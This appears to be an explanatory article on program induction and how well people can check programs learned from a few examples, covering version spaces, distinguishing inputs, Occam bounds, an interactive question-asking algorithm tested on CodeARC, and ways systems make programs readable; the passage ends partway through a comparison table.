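# Can people check programs that a machine has learned from a few examples?

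## Programs learned from a few examples, and what it means to check one

Program induction is the branch of computer science in which a machine works out a program from examples of what the program should do. A program here means any exact procedure that turns an input into an output, such as a spreadsheet formula, a set of logical rules, a few lines of code, or a list of steps in plain English. The person who needs the program supplies a few inputs with their correct outputs. The machine looks for a procedure that reproduces those outputs, then runs it on inputs that nobody has worked out by hand. In *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, Chan and Cotterell (2026) give the typical case of a spreadsheet user who knows how a column of names should look but cannot write the code to format it that way.

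Most machine learning produces a large collection of numbers that a person can learn almost nothing from by reading. A program learner instead produces text, and Gulwani and Jain (2019), in *Programming by Examples*, count it as an advantage that the user can read and even edit the result. Cropper and Dumančić (2020), in *Inductive Logic Programming At 30*, hold that logic is close enough to natural language that such programs "can be easily read by humans". But checking a program involves more than being able to read it, so readability alone doesn't show that people can check what the machine has learned.

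### Three families of learner

In programming by example, the user gives input-output pairs and the system returns a program that reproduces them. The best-known product is Flash Fill, which has been part of Microsoft Excel since the 2013 edition. It builds on *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples* (Gulwani, 2011), which presents a small language for manipulating text and a method for finding programs in it. The demonstration in Microsoft's *Using Flash Fill in Excel* has first names in one column and last names in the next. The user types one full name into a third column and begins typing another, and Excel fills in the rest using a program the user never sees. Gulwani, Polozov and Singh (2017) point out in *Program Synthesis* that a system may show its program to the user for debugging and reuse, or hide it and use it for a one-off job, as Flash Fill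 does. Other tools extract tables from log files, or take a teacher's correction to one student's code and apply it to other students who made the same mistake.

Inductive logic programming (ILP) learns rules in formal logic. The learner is given background facts, positive examples and negative examples. It looks for rules that, together with the facts, entail (logically imply) all of the positive examples and none of the negative ones, or as nearly so as possible. Cropper and Dumančić's first example involves four people. Alice builds lego for a living, enjoys lego and is happy. Bob has the same job but does not enjoy lego and is not happy. Claire and Dave are estate agents and neither is happy, although Claire enjoys lego. An ILP system can return the rule that anyone who is a lego builder and enjoys lego is happy. Rules can also refer to themselves. For example, a system can learn to find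 the last letter of any word from three examples, "machine" with "e", "learning" with "g" and "algorithm" with "m". It learns two rules. If nothing follows the first letter, that letter is the last one. Otherwise, the last letter of the word is the last letter of whatever follows the first.

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, are the newest family. Wang, Zelikman and colleagues (2023), in *Hypothesis Search*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4 puzzles in which a hidden rule turns one coloured grid into another. In one version of their method, the model wrote 64 candidate rules in English for each puzzle, condensed them to eight, and wrote eight programs for each of those rules in Python, a general-purpose programming language. The researchers ran every program on the examples and sent the failures back to the model for revision. The prompts in *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling* (2023) follow a similar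 loop, in which the model states a rule, receives the cases where the rule gave the wrong output, and tries again. The model can then apply its verbal rule directly or translate it into Python. The choice matters to anyone checking the result. One of the English rules in Wang and colleagues' paper includes the instruction to "expand or duplicate them according to the specified pattern", which reads smoothly but leaves open which pattern to use and whether to expand or duplicate. A computer cannot run that instruction until a person or a model has decided what it means.

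### Fitting the examples and doing what the user meant

Many learners produce programs in a domain-specific language, a small programming language for one kind of task. The language in Du's *When Is Program Structure Required?* (2026) has one instruction, find-and-replace, and a program is a sequence of one to five replacements. Gulwani and Jain give a toy language for text with three operations: cut a piece out of the input, supply a fixed piece of text, and join pieces together. A program in this language can turn "evan chang" into "evanchang@cs.colorado.edu" by joining the first word, the last word and a fixed ending.

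The designer of such a language wants it large enough to express the tasks people bring and small enough for a computer to search quickly. The learner cannot learn a program that the language cannot express. Chan and Cotterell use language models partly to avoid this limit, since a model that writes Python can produce a far wider range of programs.

A *consistent program* is one that reproduces every example given. A computer can check this without help by running the program on the examples and comparing the outputs. An *intended program* is one that does what the user wants on every input it will receive. The examples alone cannot establish this because they cover only a few of those inputs. In Du's language, replacing "ex" with "azw" and then "wa" with "y" turns "dzexa" into "dzazy". Replacing "exa" with "azy" does the same in one step. Both programs are consistent with that example, but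 they can give different outputs on other strings. The set of all consistent programs in a language, called the *version space*, is often enormous.

The user's intention may also be less settled than the definition suggests. Gulwani and colleagues observe that users often do not imagine the full scope of what they want until they start working with a programmer or a system. For example, a person may know how she wants the names on her screen handled but not have thought about the kinds of name that will arrive next month.

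### A column of names

Suppose a user wants to shorten names. She shows the system that "Ada Lovelace" should become "A. Lovelace" and "Alan Turing" should become "A. Turing". Here are three programs that fit:

- **P1:** the first letter, a full stop, the last word.
- **P2:** the letter "A", a full stop, the last word.
- **P3:** the first letter, a full stop, the second word.

The table shows what they do with the two examples and with three new inputs.

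| Input | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada Lovelace | A. Lovelace | A. Lovelace | A. Lovelace |
| Alan Turing | A. Turing | A. Turing | A. Turing |
| Grace Hopper | G. Hopper | A. Hopper | G. Hopper |
| Ada King Lovelace | A. Lovelace | A. Lovelace | A. King |
| Plato | P. Plato | A. Plato | an error, or "P." with nothing after it |

Both examples happen to begin with "A", and P2 treats that coincidence as a rule. A reader can see that P2 is a bad program even without the Grace Hopper case, because most names begin with some other letter. Designers of these systems know about this problem too. Gulwani and Jain's general rules for choosing between consistent programs include a preference for programs with fewer constants (fixed values written into the program), to force the program to generalise.

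P1 and P3 are harder to tell apart. "The last word" and "the second word" both sound like reasonable descriptions of a surname, and they pick out the same word in every two-word name. In a notation that numbers the words and uses negative numbers to count from the end, the two programs would differ only in one place, where one has −1 and the other has 2. A reader could read both carefully, understand every instruction, and see nothing wrong with either. To notice the difference, the reader has to think of a name with three words.

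Whether the difference matters depends on the column. If every name in it has two words and always will, P1 and P3 are both intended programs, and the user can choose either. If the column contains Ada King Lovelace and the user wants "A. Lovelace", P3 is wrong. If it contains Plato and the user wants that name left unchanged, all three programs are wrong, and the intended program needs an extra instruction for single-word names, which the two examples give a learner no reason to add.

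### What "inspectable" runs together

When people call a learned program inspectable, they may mean that a person can do any of three things. One is to predict what the program will do. For example, given P3 and the input "Ada King Lovelace", she would answer "A. King". To do this, she has to follow the instructions correctly but doesn't have to judge whether they are right.

Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, based their definition of comprehensibility on this ability. They took the idea from school reading tests, in which a child reads a passage and answers questions about it, some of which require an inference. In their version, a person studies a short set of rules and then applies them. In one of their examples, a relation called "p" holds between two people when the first is a parent of someone who is a parent of the second. Given that John is Mary's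 father and Mary is Harry's mother, the person must decide whether "p" holds between John and Harry. It does, because "p" is the grandparent relation with an uninformative name. *Comprehensibility* is how accurately people can apply a program to new cases after studying it briefly, and the formal measure averages this over a group of people.

Judging whether the program's output is what the user wanted is a different ability. It requires knowing what the shortened names are for, and neither the program nor programming skill provides that knowledge. For example, a historian compiling an index might prefer "A. King" for "Ada King Lovelace", although it looks like a mistake, because King was the surname Ada Lovelace took on marriage and Lovelace came from her husband's title.

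Another ability is finding the inputs on which the program fails. In a comprehension test, the examiner chooses the new cases. A user with a column of names and a program that has handled every example correctly has to think of "Ada King Lovelace" herself, come across it in the data, or get it from a tool that searches for such cases. She can be excellent at working out what P3 does with any name she is given and still never think of one that would show the fault.

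*Checkability* is how reliably a person can tell, with limited time, whether a learned program is the intended one. A user who rejects P3 for a good reason has usually used all three abilities: she thought of a three-word name, worked out or saw what P3 does with it, and recognised the result as wrong. If any of these is missing, she accepts P3. Reliability also includes accepting correct programs, since a person who rejected every program would catch all the faulty ones but be no use as a checker.

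A program can therefore be easy to understand but still hard to check. P1 and P3 are about equally easy to apply, and a perfect score on both gives no reason to prefer either. People can also catch a fault without understanding the program at all. The spreadsheet user who sees "A. Hopper" next to "Grace Hopper" knows that something has gone wrong, even if she has never seen any code.

### Reading the program and looking at its outputs

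That user is checking by outputs: she runs the program, or lets Excel run it, and looks at the results. Le, Raza and colleagues (2017) write in *Interactive Program Synthesis* that Flash Fill was made for this situation. The user cares about a small number of rows and not about the program, so she can scan the column and type another example if a cell is wrong. They add that this becomes cumbersome or impossible when the spreadsheet is large.

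One way to check a program is to read its text, which covers every possible input at once, including those that have not arrived yet. A reader can see from the text of P2 that it is wrong for all names that do not begin with "A". The reader must know the programming language, though, and for people who do not, Gulwani and Jain suggest that the system paraphrase the program in ordinary words. However, neither the code nor the paraphrase of P3 contains any three-word names, so the reader has to think of those cases.

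Checking outputs also misses errors on inputs that the program has not yet run on. The user could check the outputs for a thousand two-word names and still not know whether she has P1 or P3. Some wrong outputs are also much easier to notice than others. Gulwani and Jain describe a user who wants the year from entries such as "Missing page numbers, 1993" and "64-67, 1995". If she gives only the first entry as an example, "extract the first number" and "extract the last number" both fit, and both sound sensible. On the second entry, "extract the first number" returns 64, which stands out in a column of years. But "A. King" looks exactly like a shortened name, so in a column of shortened names the user will catch the error only if she compares it with the original.

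A system can do part of the search for revealing cases. An input on which two consistent programs give different outputs is a *distinguishing input* for the pair. "Ada King Lovelace" is one for P1 and P3, and "Grace Hopper" is one for P2 and either of the others. Gulwani and Jain describe systems that generate several consistent programs, look for an input on which they disagree, and prompt the user for the right output. She no longer has to think of the awkward name, but she still has to know what output she wants for it. The form of the prompt also matters. If the system shows her P1, P2 and P3 and has her pick one, she can only choose a program that will fail on "Plato". If it shows her "Plato" and lets her type the output, she can enter "Plato", which rules out all three programs, and the learner must then find one unlike any of them.

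Reading a program and running it also complement each other. A person who reads "the last word" in P1 may wonder which names don't end in a surname, think of Martin Luther King Jr., run the program on that name, and get "M. Jr."

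## What a few examples leave undecided

P1, P2 and P3 all fit the two examples, and that list was short only because a person wrote it by hand. According to *FlashMeta* (Polozov and Gulwani, 2015), up to 10^30 programs in a practical domain-specific language can fit a user's examples. Any of them could be the program the user intended. To be certain that the system returned the right one, a person would have to rule out every other program that fits the examples but gives a different output for some future input.

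### Storing 10^30 programs

A computer cannot list 10^30 programs one at a time, but it can store them because they share most of their parts. The structure that exploits this sharing is a *version space algebra*. *PBD using version space algebra* (2001) describes it as a way of building large version spaces out of small ones. (PBD is programming by demonstration, in which the user carries out a task by hand and the machine works out the procedure.) The main operations are union and join. The union of two sets contains every program that belongs to either set. A join takes an operator that needs several parts and a set of candidates for each part, and covers every combination of those candidates.

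The substring operator in Flash Fill's language shows how much space a join saves. It cuts out the part of a text between a start position and an end position. Suppose a user wants the file type from each name in a list and shows that "report.pdf" should give "pdf". The system works backwards from the output. The letters "pdf" occur only once in the input, so the cut must start just before them and end just after. The system then collects ways to describe each position. The start could be after the seventh character, three characters from the end, after the first full stop, or after the last full stop. The end could be after the tenth character, at the end of the text, or at the end of the second or last run of letters.

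All four descriptions of the start give the same position, and all four descriptions of the end give the same position, so any start can be combined with any end. The computer can therefore represent 16 programs by storing eight descriptions. With a thousand descriptions of each position, it would store 2,000 descriptions and represent a million programs.

Joining pieces of text multiplies the number of possible programs again. Polozov and Gulwani draw the structure for the output "425". A program can produce this output whole, as "4" and "25", as "42" and "5", or as three separate digits. The structure holds all four routes but stores the set of ways to produce "5" only once, although two routes use it. If there were ten ways to produce each of the six possible pieces, the computer would store 60 small programs, which would combine into 1,210 complete ones. The gap widens quickly with longer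 outputs. The phone number "(323) 708-7700", from another of their examples, has 14 characters. There are 8,192 ways to divide it into consecutive pieces, but they all draw on the same 105 stretches of text.

More examples shrink the set of programs that fit. If the user adds that "minutes.docx" should give "docx", a program can no longer start after the seventh character or three characters from the end, and it can no longer end after the tenth character. That leaves two starts and three ends, or six programs.

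The system has to return one of these programs, and it usually chooses with a ranking function, which scores how likely each program is to be right on new inputs. Polozov and Gulwani call designing a good ranking function an open problem. The user sees only the top-ranked program, not how many others it was ranked against or how close their scores were.

### Questions that split the set

The number 10^30 overstates the checker's problem in one respect, because many of those programs behave identically on every input anyone will give them. Only the differences in their behavior matter. The table shows what the six surviving programs do with two new file names.

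| Start of cut | End of cut | archive.tar.gz | song.mp3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| after the first full stop | end of the text | tar.gz | mp3 |
| after the first full stop | end of the last run of letters | tar.gz | mp |
| after the first full stop | end of the second run of letters | tar | mp |
| after the last full stop | end of the text | gz | mp3 |
| after the last full stop | end of the last run of letters | gz | mp |
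| after the last full stop | end of the second run of letters | error | mp |

Both file names are distinguishing inputs for some pairs of programs. *Oracle-Guided Component-Based Program Synthesis* (Jha, Gulwani and colleagues, 2010) describes a learner that gets the information it lacks from an outside source of answers, called an oracle. *User Interaction Models for Disambiguation in Programming by Example* (Mayer, Soares and colleagues) summarises the method, which takes two programs that fit the examples and generates an input on which their outputs differ. The correct output for that input rules out at least one of the two.

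How many programs an answer rules out depends on the input. If the system asks about "song.mp3" and the user answers "mp3", two programs remain, but an answer of "mp" would leave four. Asking about "archive.tar.gz" first is better because no answer leaves more than two. If the user answers "gz", the two remaining programs give different outputs for "song.mp3", so asking about that input next leaves one. If every question could halve the set, 100 questions would be enough to get from 10^30 programs to one.

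Mayer and colleagues changed the method for their tool, FlashProg. It runs many candidate programs instead of two, and it bases its questions on rows in the user's own data instead of generating inputs. But a difference between programs that doesn't show up in her current data can't produce a question. For example, if no file name in her folder has two full stops, she won't be asked to choose between the first and the last.

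Le and colleagues tested automatic questions on 457 text tasks for Flash Fill. Their system drew 2,000 programs from the version space, grouped them by their outputs, and asked about the row with the highest score for resolving the ambiguity. It stopped when no question scored above a threshold, and it ended on a wrong program in only two tasks. That is a very good result, but the researchers set the threshold to the average score on the same tasks. The questions did less to reduce effort. Compared with a user who reads down the column and corrects the first wrong row, a user who answered the questions read fewer rows in 113 tasks, more in 71, and the same number in 273.

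Systems of this kind never ask the user about an input on which all their candidate programs agree. For example, all six programs in the table fail on a file called "README", which has no full stop. If the user wants an empty cell there, all six are wrong, but the system won't ask about that file.

### Knowing when no difference is left

The system could stop asking questions if it could prove that the remaining programs agree on every possible input. In some restricted languages it can. Jha and colleagues work with programs that have no loops, and they use SMT solvers, which search for values that satisfy a logical formula. Suppose the inputs are 32-bit numbers. A formula can express the condition that two programs both fit the examples but give different outputs for some number x. There are about 4.3 billion candidates for x, and a loop-free program finishes on all of them, so a machine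 can determine whether the formula has a solution. If the solver finds an x, the system asks the user about it. If the solver proves there is none, the programs are equivalent and it doesn't matter which one the user gets. Gulwani, Jha and colleagues (2010), in *Component-based Synthesis Applied to Bitvector Programs*, work under a similar restriction, assembling straight-line programs from a library of components.

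In a full programming language such as Python, no general procedure can decide whether two programs are equivalent, meaning that they give the same output on every input. For any program Q, let program A return 0 on every input, and let program B take a whole number n, run Q for n steps, and return 1 if Q has finished by then and 0 otherwise. A and B are equivalent exactly when Q never finishes. So a procedure that could decide equivalence for every pair of programs could also decide whether any given program ever finishes. That is the halting problem, and computer scientists have known since the 1930s that no procedure solves it in every case.

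This limit applies to a single method that works for all pairs of programs. Many individual pairs are easy to compare, and one input on which two programs give different outputs proves that they differ. But a system for Python has no reliable way to confirm that no such input exists. Two programs that give the same outputs on a million inputs may still differ on another.

Even in a restricted language, a solver can prove that the remaining candidate programs are equivalent only if it can handle the language's operations. Polozov and Gulwani give the example of a small language for selecting elements of a web page. The solver would need a logical description of how browsers lay out pages, which is too hard even for simple real queries. A proof of equivalence also doesn't help the user if all the candidates are wrong about "README".

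### How many examples would be enough

If a checker can't compare programs on every input, she can settle for a learned program that is wrong on only a small fraction of the inputs it will receive. Learning theory can be used to estimate how many examples this takes, assuming the examples are a random sample of those inputs.

A program that gives the wrong output on a fraction e of inputs fits one random example with probability 1 − e and m random examples with probability (1 − e)^m. A program that is wrong on 10% of inputs has a 59% chance of fitting five examples.

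A learner, however, searches a huge number of programs and returns one because it fits the examples. About a million programs can be specified with 20 yes-or-no choices, or 20 bits. If each of them were wrong on 10% of inputs, about 619,000 would still fit five random examples, and about 28 would fit 100. With 169 examples, the expected number drops to 0.02, and only then is fitting the examples good evidence against an error rate that high.

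The general result, often called the Occam bound, covers programs of every length at once. Let δ be the risk of a misleading sample that the checker is willing to run, for example 0.05. Divide that risk among the programs, giving a program of L bits the share δ × 2^−L. These shares add up to no more than δ, provided that no program's code is the beginning of another's. The probability (1 − e)^m is never more than exp(−em), where exp is the exponential function. Setting exp(−em) equal to the program's share and solving for e gives the bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every program of L bits that fits all m examples has

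error ≤ (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m

where ln is the natural logarithm. Here is what that requires for an error rate of at most 10% with δ = 0.05.

| Length of program | Random examples needed |
|---|---|
| 20 bits | 169 |
| 40 bits | 308 |
| 200 bits | 1,417 |

These are short programs. An instruction to replace two particular letters with two others takes about 19 bits, and 200 bits is 25 characters of text at eight bits each. With five examples, the formula limits the error of a 20-bit program to 337%, which is uninformative because the error can't exceed 100%.

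The Occam bound is a worst-case guarantee, so it doesn't imply that a program learned from five examples is probably wrong. Flash Fill often succeeds with one or two, because its designers chose a language and a ranking suited to the tasks people use it for. Chan and Cotterell prove a version of the bound that accounts for such knowledge. It replaces the program's length with a measure of how improbable the program seemed beforehand, so a program with a prior probability of one in eight counts as three bits. Guaranteeing an error rate of 10% for that program takes 51 examples. Even a program that counted as zero bits would need 30, so five random examples cannot provide that guarantee for any program.

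### Testing the program afterwards

The checker needs far fewer examples if she tests the finished program on random inputs the system hasn't seen, comparing its outputs with the right ones. Because she is testing only one program, its length doesn't affect how many tests she needs, whether it is 20 bits or 20,000. A program that is wrong on 10% of inputs passes 28 such tests with probability 5.2%, and 29 with probability 4.7%, so 29 passes in a row support an error rate below 10% at 95% confidence.

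For a long program, this takes far fewer examples than the 1,417 in the table. It works only if the tests played no part in choosing the program. If the program fails on test 12 and the learner uses that case to produce a new program, the checker has to start again with fresh inputs.

The calculation also assumes that cases are chosen at random, but users rarely choose them that way. They tend to start at the top of the list, and the top of a sorted list can be unusual. In the initials example, the two names both began with "A". Users also supply few cases. Participants in the study behind *PBD using version space algebra* did not want to demonstrate more than one or two iterations of a task.

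Someone must also know the right output for each of the 29 cases. This is easy for file types, but for a column of 60 rows, working out 29 answers independently means doing about half the work the program was supposed to save her.

Random testing is weakest at finding errors on rare inputs. If a program is wrong only on a kind of file name that turns up once in a thousand, it has a 97% chance of passing 29 random tests, yet it would make about 50 errors on a list of 50,000 files. Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1% takes 299 passes in a row, and that still allows for up to 500 errors in the list. A single well-chosen input such as "archive.tar.gz" can expose a fault that hundreds of random ones would miss, but a handful of chosen inputs can't be used to estimate the overall error rate.

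### Choosing questions about Python programs

Chan and Cotterell's algorithm is designed to combine parts of both approaches. It learns programs in Python, where nobody can list the version space and program equivalence is undecidable, and it asks the user as few questions as it can.

Given the starting examples, a language model generates new inputs of a similar kind, and the algorithm keeps a sample of 64. The model also writes 64 candidate programs. The algorithm runs every program on every input in the sample, and any run that exceeds a time limit counts as returning an error. Programs that give the same outputs on the whole sample count as equivalent and go into the same class. Each class starts with a weight equal to the model's probability for the programs in it.

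The algorithm then picks the input whose output is hardest to predict from the current weights and requests the correct output. It drops every program that produces a different output and raises the weights of the rest in proportion. If too few programs remain, the model writes new ones using all the examples so far. When a single class holds more than half the weight, the algorithm stops and returns a program from that class.

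The guarantee on the number of questions depends on how informative each one is. In the file-name table, if the six programs had equal weight, the most likely answers about "archive.tar.gz" would each have probability one third, so any answer would at least triple the weights of the surviving programs. Chan and Cotterell measure this in bits. A question guarantees γ bits if every possible answer multiplies the surviving weights by at least 2^γ. The question about "archive.tar.gz" therefore guarantees 1.58 bits, while the one about "song.mp3" guarantees only 0.58.

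Let p be the starting weight of the class that contains the intended program, and suppose every question guarantees at least γ bits. No correct answer rules out the intended class, so its weight grows by a factor of 2^γ or more each time until some class has more than half the weight. This takes at most (1/γ) × log₂(1/(2p)) questions, rounded down, plus one. With one bit per question, an intended class that starts at one in a thousand takes at most 9 questions, and one that starts at one in a million takes at most 19. Unlike the number of random tests, this limit doesn't grow directly as the user asks for a lower error rate.

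But the bound is about when the algorithm stops, and the algorithm can stop on the wrong program. This happens exactly when some wrong class started with more weight than the right one and none of the questions ruled it out. If the model's probabilities are accurate, the chance of ending in the right class is guaranteed only to be above one half.

Agreement on the sample is weak evidence. With 64 inputs and δ = 0.05, the Occam bound limits the error of a 20-bit program to 26% and gives no limit for a 200-bit program. A bigger sample would tighten the bound, but it would also split the candidates into more classes and so require more questions. The bound also applies only to inputs like those the language model made up, and the user's real data may be different.

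### What happened on CodeARC

Chan and Cotterell tested the method on CodeARC, a benchmark of 1,114 Python functions, each 2 to 74 lines long. The learner gets some examples of what a hidden function does and can request its output on other inputs, up to 30 examples in all. They compared the method with the benchmark's own, in which a language model decides what to ask and when to stop. A separate tool scored the results by searching for an input on which the returned program and the hidden function differ, so "correct" means the tool found none. The table gives the results with one starting example.

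| Language model | Correct, model alone | Correct, with algorithm | Examples used, model alone | Examples used, with algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13% | 17% | 19.0 | 15.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13% | 21% | 16.6 | 12.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15% | 23% | 19.5 | 9.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 25% | 33% | 11.1 | 10.8 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 6% | 24% | 13.3 | 5.9 |
| Ministral 8B | 24% | 17% | 16.2 | 13.5 |

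The algorithm did better with five of the six models and worse with Ministral. Starting with ten examples helped. The best result overall was 42%, for the larger Qwen model. All six are small open models from 2024 and 2025, much weaker than the leading systems of 2026, so the percentages are a poor guide to what the method would achieve today. Chan and Cotterell expect stronger models to narrow the gap.

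In 13% to 49% of runs, depending on the model, the language model never wrote a program that fitted all the answers, a failure the user would at least know about. In another 34% to 63%, the algorithm stopped with a majority for one class and returned a wrong program. Of the runs that stopped with a majority, only 28% to 48% returned a correct program, so a user who took "more than half the weight" to mean "probably right" would have been mistaken with every model tested. Chan and Cotterell trace much of this to overconfidence, since the class with the most weight was the right one far less often than its weight implied. Runs that returned a program had used fewer than three examples on average, including the one they started with.

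Choosing inputs by expected information instead of at random saved about one example per run, but accuracy was about the same. Asking questions did help compared with asking none, since the larger Qwen model got 22% correct when it just returned a program from the top-ranked class. Questions could only find a correct program if the candidates included one, and then every way of choosing questions found it within a few rounds.

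All of these results also depend on perfect answers. In CodeARC, the hidden function supplies the answers, so they are never wrong, missing or "it depends". Chan and Cotterell leave users who make mistakes to future work. Their current algorithm permanently gives a weight of zero to any program that contradicts an answer, so one wrong answer eliminates the program the user wants. Someone who gets one answer in 20 wrong would answer nine questions without a mistake only 63% of the time. The user may also not have decided on an answer, for example on whether the file type of "archive.tar.gz" is "gz" or "tar.gz".

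## How learning systems make their programs readable

A user can answer all of a system's questions about outputs without seeing the program, but she has to read it to judge how it handles inputs the questions didn't cover. How well she can do this depends partly on the designers, who chose the language, which of the programs that fit the examples the learner should prefer, and what appears on her screen. Most of these choices make the program shorter or its words more familiar. Both can help, but neither guarantees that the program is correct.

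### Small languages and short programs

The simplest method is to give the learner few instructions and have it prefer short programs. A person who knows a language with three operations will never meet a fourth. Grand, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *LILO*, write out the usual form of the preference. The learner looks for the program with the highest value of

log p(examples | program) + log p(program | language)

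The first term is zero for a program that reproduces every example and minus infinity for any other, so only consistent programs remain candidates. The second term falls as the program grows, because each instruction multiplies the probability by a number below one. In a language with 16 equally likely instructions, each instruction lowers the second term by four bits. A program of five instructions therefore has a probability of one in 2^20, and a program of 32 instructions has a probability of one in 2^128.

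This preference works against lookup tables. For the column of names, a lookup table would be "for Ada Lovelace return A. Lovelace, for Alan Turing return A. Turing". It fits the examples but has no answer for the next name, and unlike a real rule, it gets longer with every example. But P1 and P3 are equally long, so the preference doesn't help to choose between them.

A small language also limits which programs the system can learn. In *FlashFill++* (2022), Cambronero, Gulwani and colleagues describe a user who shows that "nov" should become "November". In a language with text operations but no dates, a program can fit this example by capitalising the word and adding "ember", but it then turns "jan" into "Janember". The program is short and anyone can read it, so the user will see that it is wrong. But because the language has no built-in month names, further examples can at best produce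 a list of special cases.

Programs can also get longer when the instructions are too basic. *DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) describes a program for sorting a list of numbers that takes 32 function calls in the starting language, and calls it "long and cryptic". This example suggests that whether people can interpret a program depends on which instructions the language has, although the paper also asserts that programs are interpretable by design.

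### Helpers without names

A learner can shorten its programs by defining new concepts and reusing them. In inductive logic programming this is called predicate invention. Muggleton and colleagues count a relation as invented if the learned program defines it but the background knowledge does not.

Suppose the background facts record only who is whose father and who is whose mother, and the learner has to find rules for "great-grandparent". Without a helper, it needs a separate rule for the father of a father of a father, another for the father of a father of a mother, and so on. There are three links with two choices for each, which makes eight rules. With a helper, it needs three:

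- p(X, Y) if p1(X, Z) and p1(Z, U) and p1(U, Y)
- p1(X, Y) if father(X, Y)
- p1(X, Y) if mother(X, Y)

Going back one more generation would double the eight rules to 16, but in the version with the helper it would just add one condition to the first rule. Muggleton and colleagues measure a program's size by counting every occurrence of a relation, function or variable. By that count, the eight rules have a size of 96 and the three rules 24.

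The helper is the relation "parent", but the learner has no information about that name. The learner builds rules by filling in templates. One common template is "A holds between X and Y if B holds between X and Z and C holds between Z and Y". It can replace A, B and C with relations it already has or with a new symbol, for which it must also find rules. The name "p1" is only a label for that symbol.

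The reader therefore has to work out what p1 means. Muggleton and colleagues call such a name private, as opposed to a public name that everyone in the group already understands, and they treat understanding as matching private names to public ones. Matching p1 to "parent" is easy, but the match can be wrong. Suppose the facts also include adoptive mothers, but none of the examples involves an adoption. A learner biased toward short programs will leave out the rule for adoptive mothers. A reader who quickly takes p1 to mean "parent" may never notice that it excludes adoptive mothers, whom she would count as parents.

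Predicate invention is one of the few methods here that researchers have tested on readers. Muggleton and colleagues found that anonymous names affected how well people understood a program.

### Libraries of reusable parts

DreamCoder applies the same idea across many tasks, repeating a cycle of three phases. It first searches for programs that solve the tasks. It then finds fragments that recur in those programs and adds them to a library as new functions. Finally, it trains a neural network on programs it has found and on others it generates from the library, so that the network can guide the next search.

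The system chooses which fragments to turn into functions by looking for the smallest combined length of the library and all the programs rewritten with it. For example, one fragment from LILO, Grand and colleagues' system, matches any vowel. Writing it out as "a or e or i or o or u" takes nine symbols, five letters and four uses of "or". If ten programs contain this fragment, they use 90 symbols for it. Defining it once in the library and referring to it with one symbol in each program reduces the total to 19. If only one program used the fragment, defining it would raise the total from nine to ten, so the system wouldn't make it a function.

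DreamCoder worked on 109 tasks involving lists of numbers and built a library of about 20 operations, including one that returns the nth largest number in a list. With this library, the sorting program takes five calls instead of 32, and Ellis and colleagues read it as taking the largest number, then the second largest, and so on. The library also made the program possible to find. The system found the short version in under ten minutes, while the researchers estimate that a brute-force search for the long one would take more than 10^72 years.

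The other 27 calls have moved into the library, where someone checking the program may still need to read them. The nth-largest function is four layers deep and depends on learned functions for "maximum" and "filter". If it found the second largest number by first removing every copy of the largest, the sorting program would fail on any list with repeated numbers, and a reader couldn't tell this from its five calls. A person can check a library function once and rely on it in every program that uses it, which saves work over 109 tasks. But someone checking only one program may have to read most of the library to check five calls.

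DreamCoder's libraries are written in lambda calculus, a notation for functions that few people outside computer science know. Grand and colleagues object that the libraries are "not necessarily interpretable" for this reason, and because a reader also needs to know the subject area.

### Names written by a language model

LILO's compression step produces functions with numbered names, such as fn_42. To make these easier to read, the system gives a language model each function's code and examples of tasks that used it, and prompts the model for a readable name and a short description. For fn_42, the vowel fragment, the model produced "vowel_regex" (a regex, or regular expression, is a pattern for matching text). Later functions could use that name, and the model named one of them "replace_consonant_with_substring".

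The code under that second name looks for something that is "not vowel_regex". In a word made only of letters, that means a consonant, but in other text it can also mean a digit, a hyphen or a space. A person who reads only the name will not think of those cases, though she might if she read the code.

Some names and descriptions were vague or wrong. In a set of drawing tasks, the model named two functions for their steps (looping, moving and rotating) rather than for the polygons they draw. It described one function as doubling a length at each step, but the length stays constant. Grand and colleagues explain that the model names the functions one after another and sometimes carries an idea from one description into the next, where it is no longer true.

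The researchers measured the value of the names by how many tasks the system solved. In text editing, a language model solved 76% of tasks on average with no library, 53% with a library of numbered functions, and 63% when the functions had names and descriptions. In the drawing tasks, it solved 21% with or without names. The text-editing results suggest that a language model uses a function better when its name means something. The same is probably true of people, but the researchers judged readability by their own inspection of the libraries.

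### Code that a programmer might have written

Another approach is to give users code in a language they already use. For *Wrex*, Drosos, Barik and colleagues interviewed seven data scientists at a large software company before building a tool for them. All seven wanted a tool that produced code they could inspect. They preferred languages such as Python to a language made for cleaning data, and they wanted to be able to change the code afterwards.

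The tool, Wrex, works inside a computational notebook, a document that mixes code with its results. In the researchers' example, a data scientist has a table of emergency calls with titles like "EMS: DIABETIC EMERGENCY". He types "EMS" next to one of them. Wrex fills in the other rows and shows him Python code that splits each title at the colon and keeps the first piece. He can then insert the code into his notebook and run it on the full table.

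Wrex's engine extends Flash Fill's, and translating Flash Fill's programs into Python doesn't make them readable. Cambronero and colleagues trace the problem to Flash Fill's language, which has only three functions that work directly on text. Having so few keeps the search fast, but a programmer would use dozens. Without an instruction for "split at the spaces", the learner has to build the same result from patterns and positions, and the translation is as roundabout as the original. Their system, FlashFill++, has more than 40 operators, 25 of them for text.

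A larger language makes the search harder. Systems like Flash Fill work backwards from the output, and some instructions are hard to run backwards. For example, infinitely many numbers round to 15. FlashFill++ handles such instructions with functions called cuts, which its designers write. A cut uses the input to limit the search to values that could plausibly have come from it, such as the numbers in the text. The designers also rank the instructions, and the system tries a lower-ranked one only when the higher-ranked ones have failed.

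This ranking makes the code look more like something a person would write, but it may also keep the system from ever building some of the programs that fit the examples. If the system finds a program that splits the name at the spaces, it may not look for one that takes the last word in a different way. A method that asks questions by comparing candidate programs could not then ask about the difference between the two.

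Cambronero and colleagues show the program each system produces for a task in which "David Walker" and "623179" should become "D-6231#walker". They also had Codex, a language model for code, rename the variables in the second program. The table describes the code in words.

| Piece of output | Flash Fill's Python | FlashFill++'s Python | Codex's name for the piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | first run of capital letters in the name | first character of the name | first_initial |
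| 6231 | everything except the last two characters of the number | first four characters of the number | number_prefix |
| walker | last run of letters, digits, dots or hyphens, in lower case | second word of the name, in lower case | last_name |

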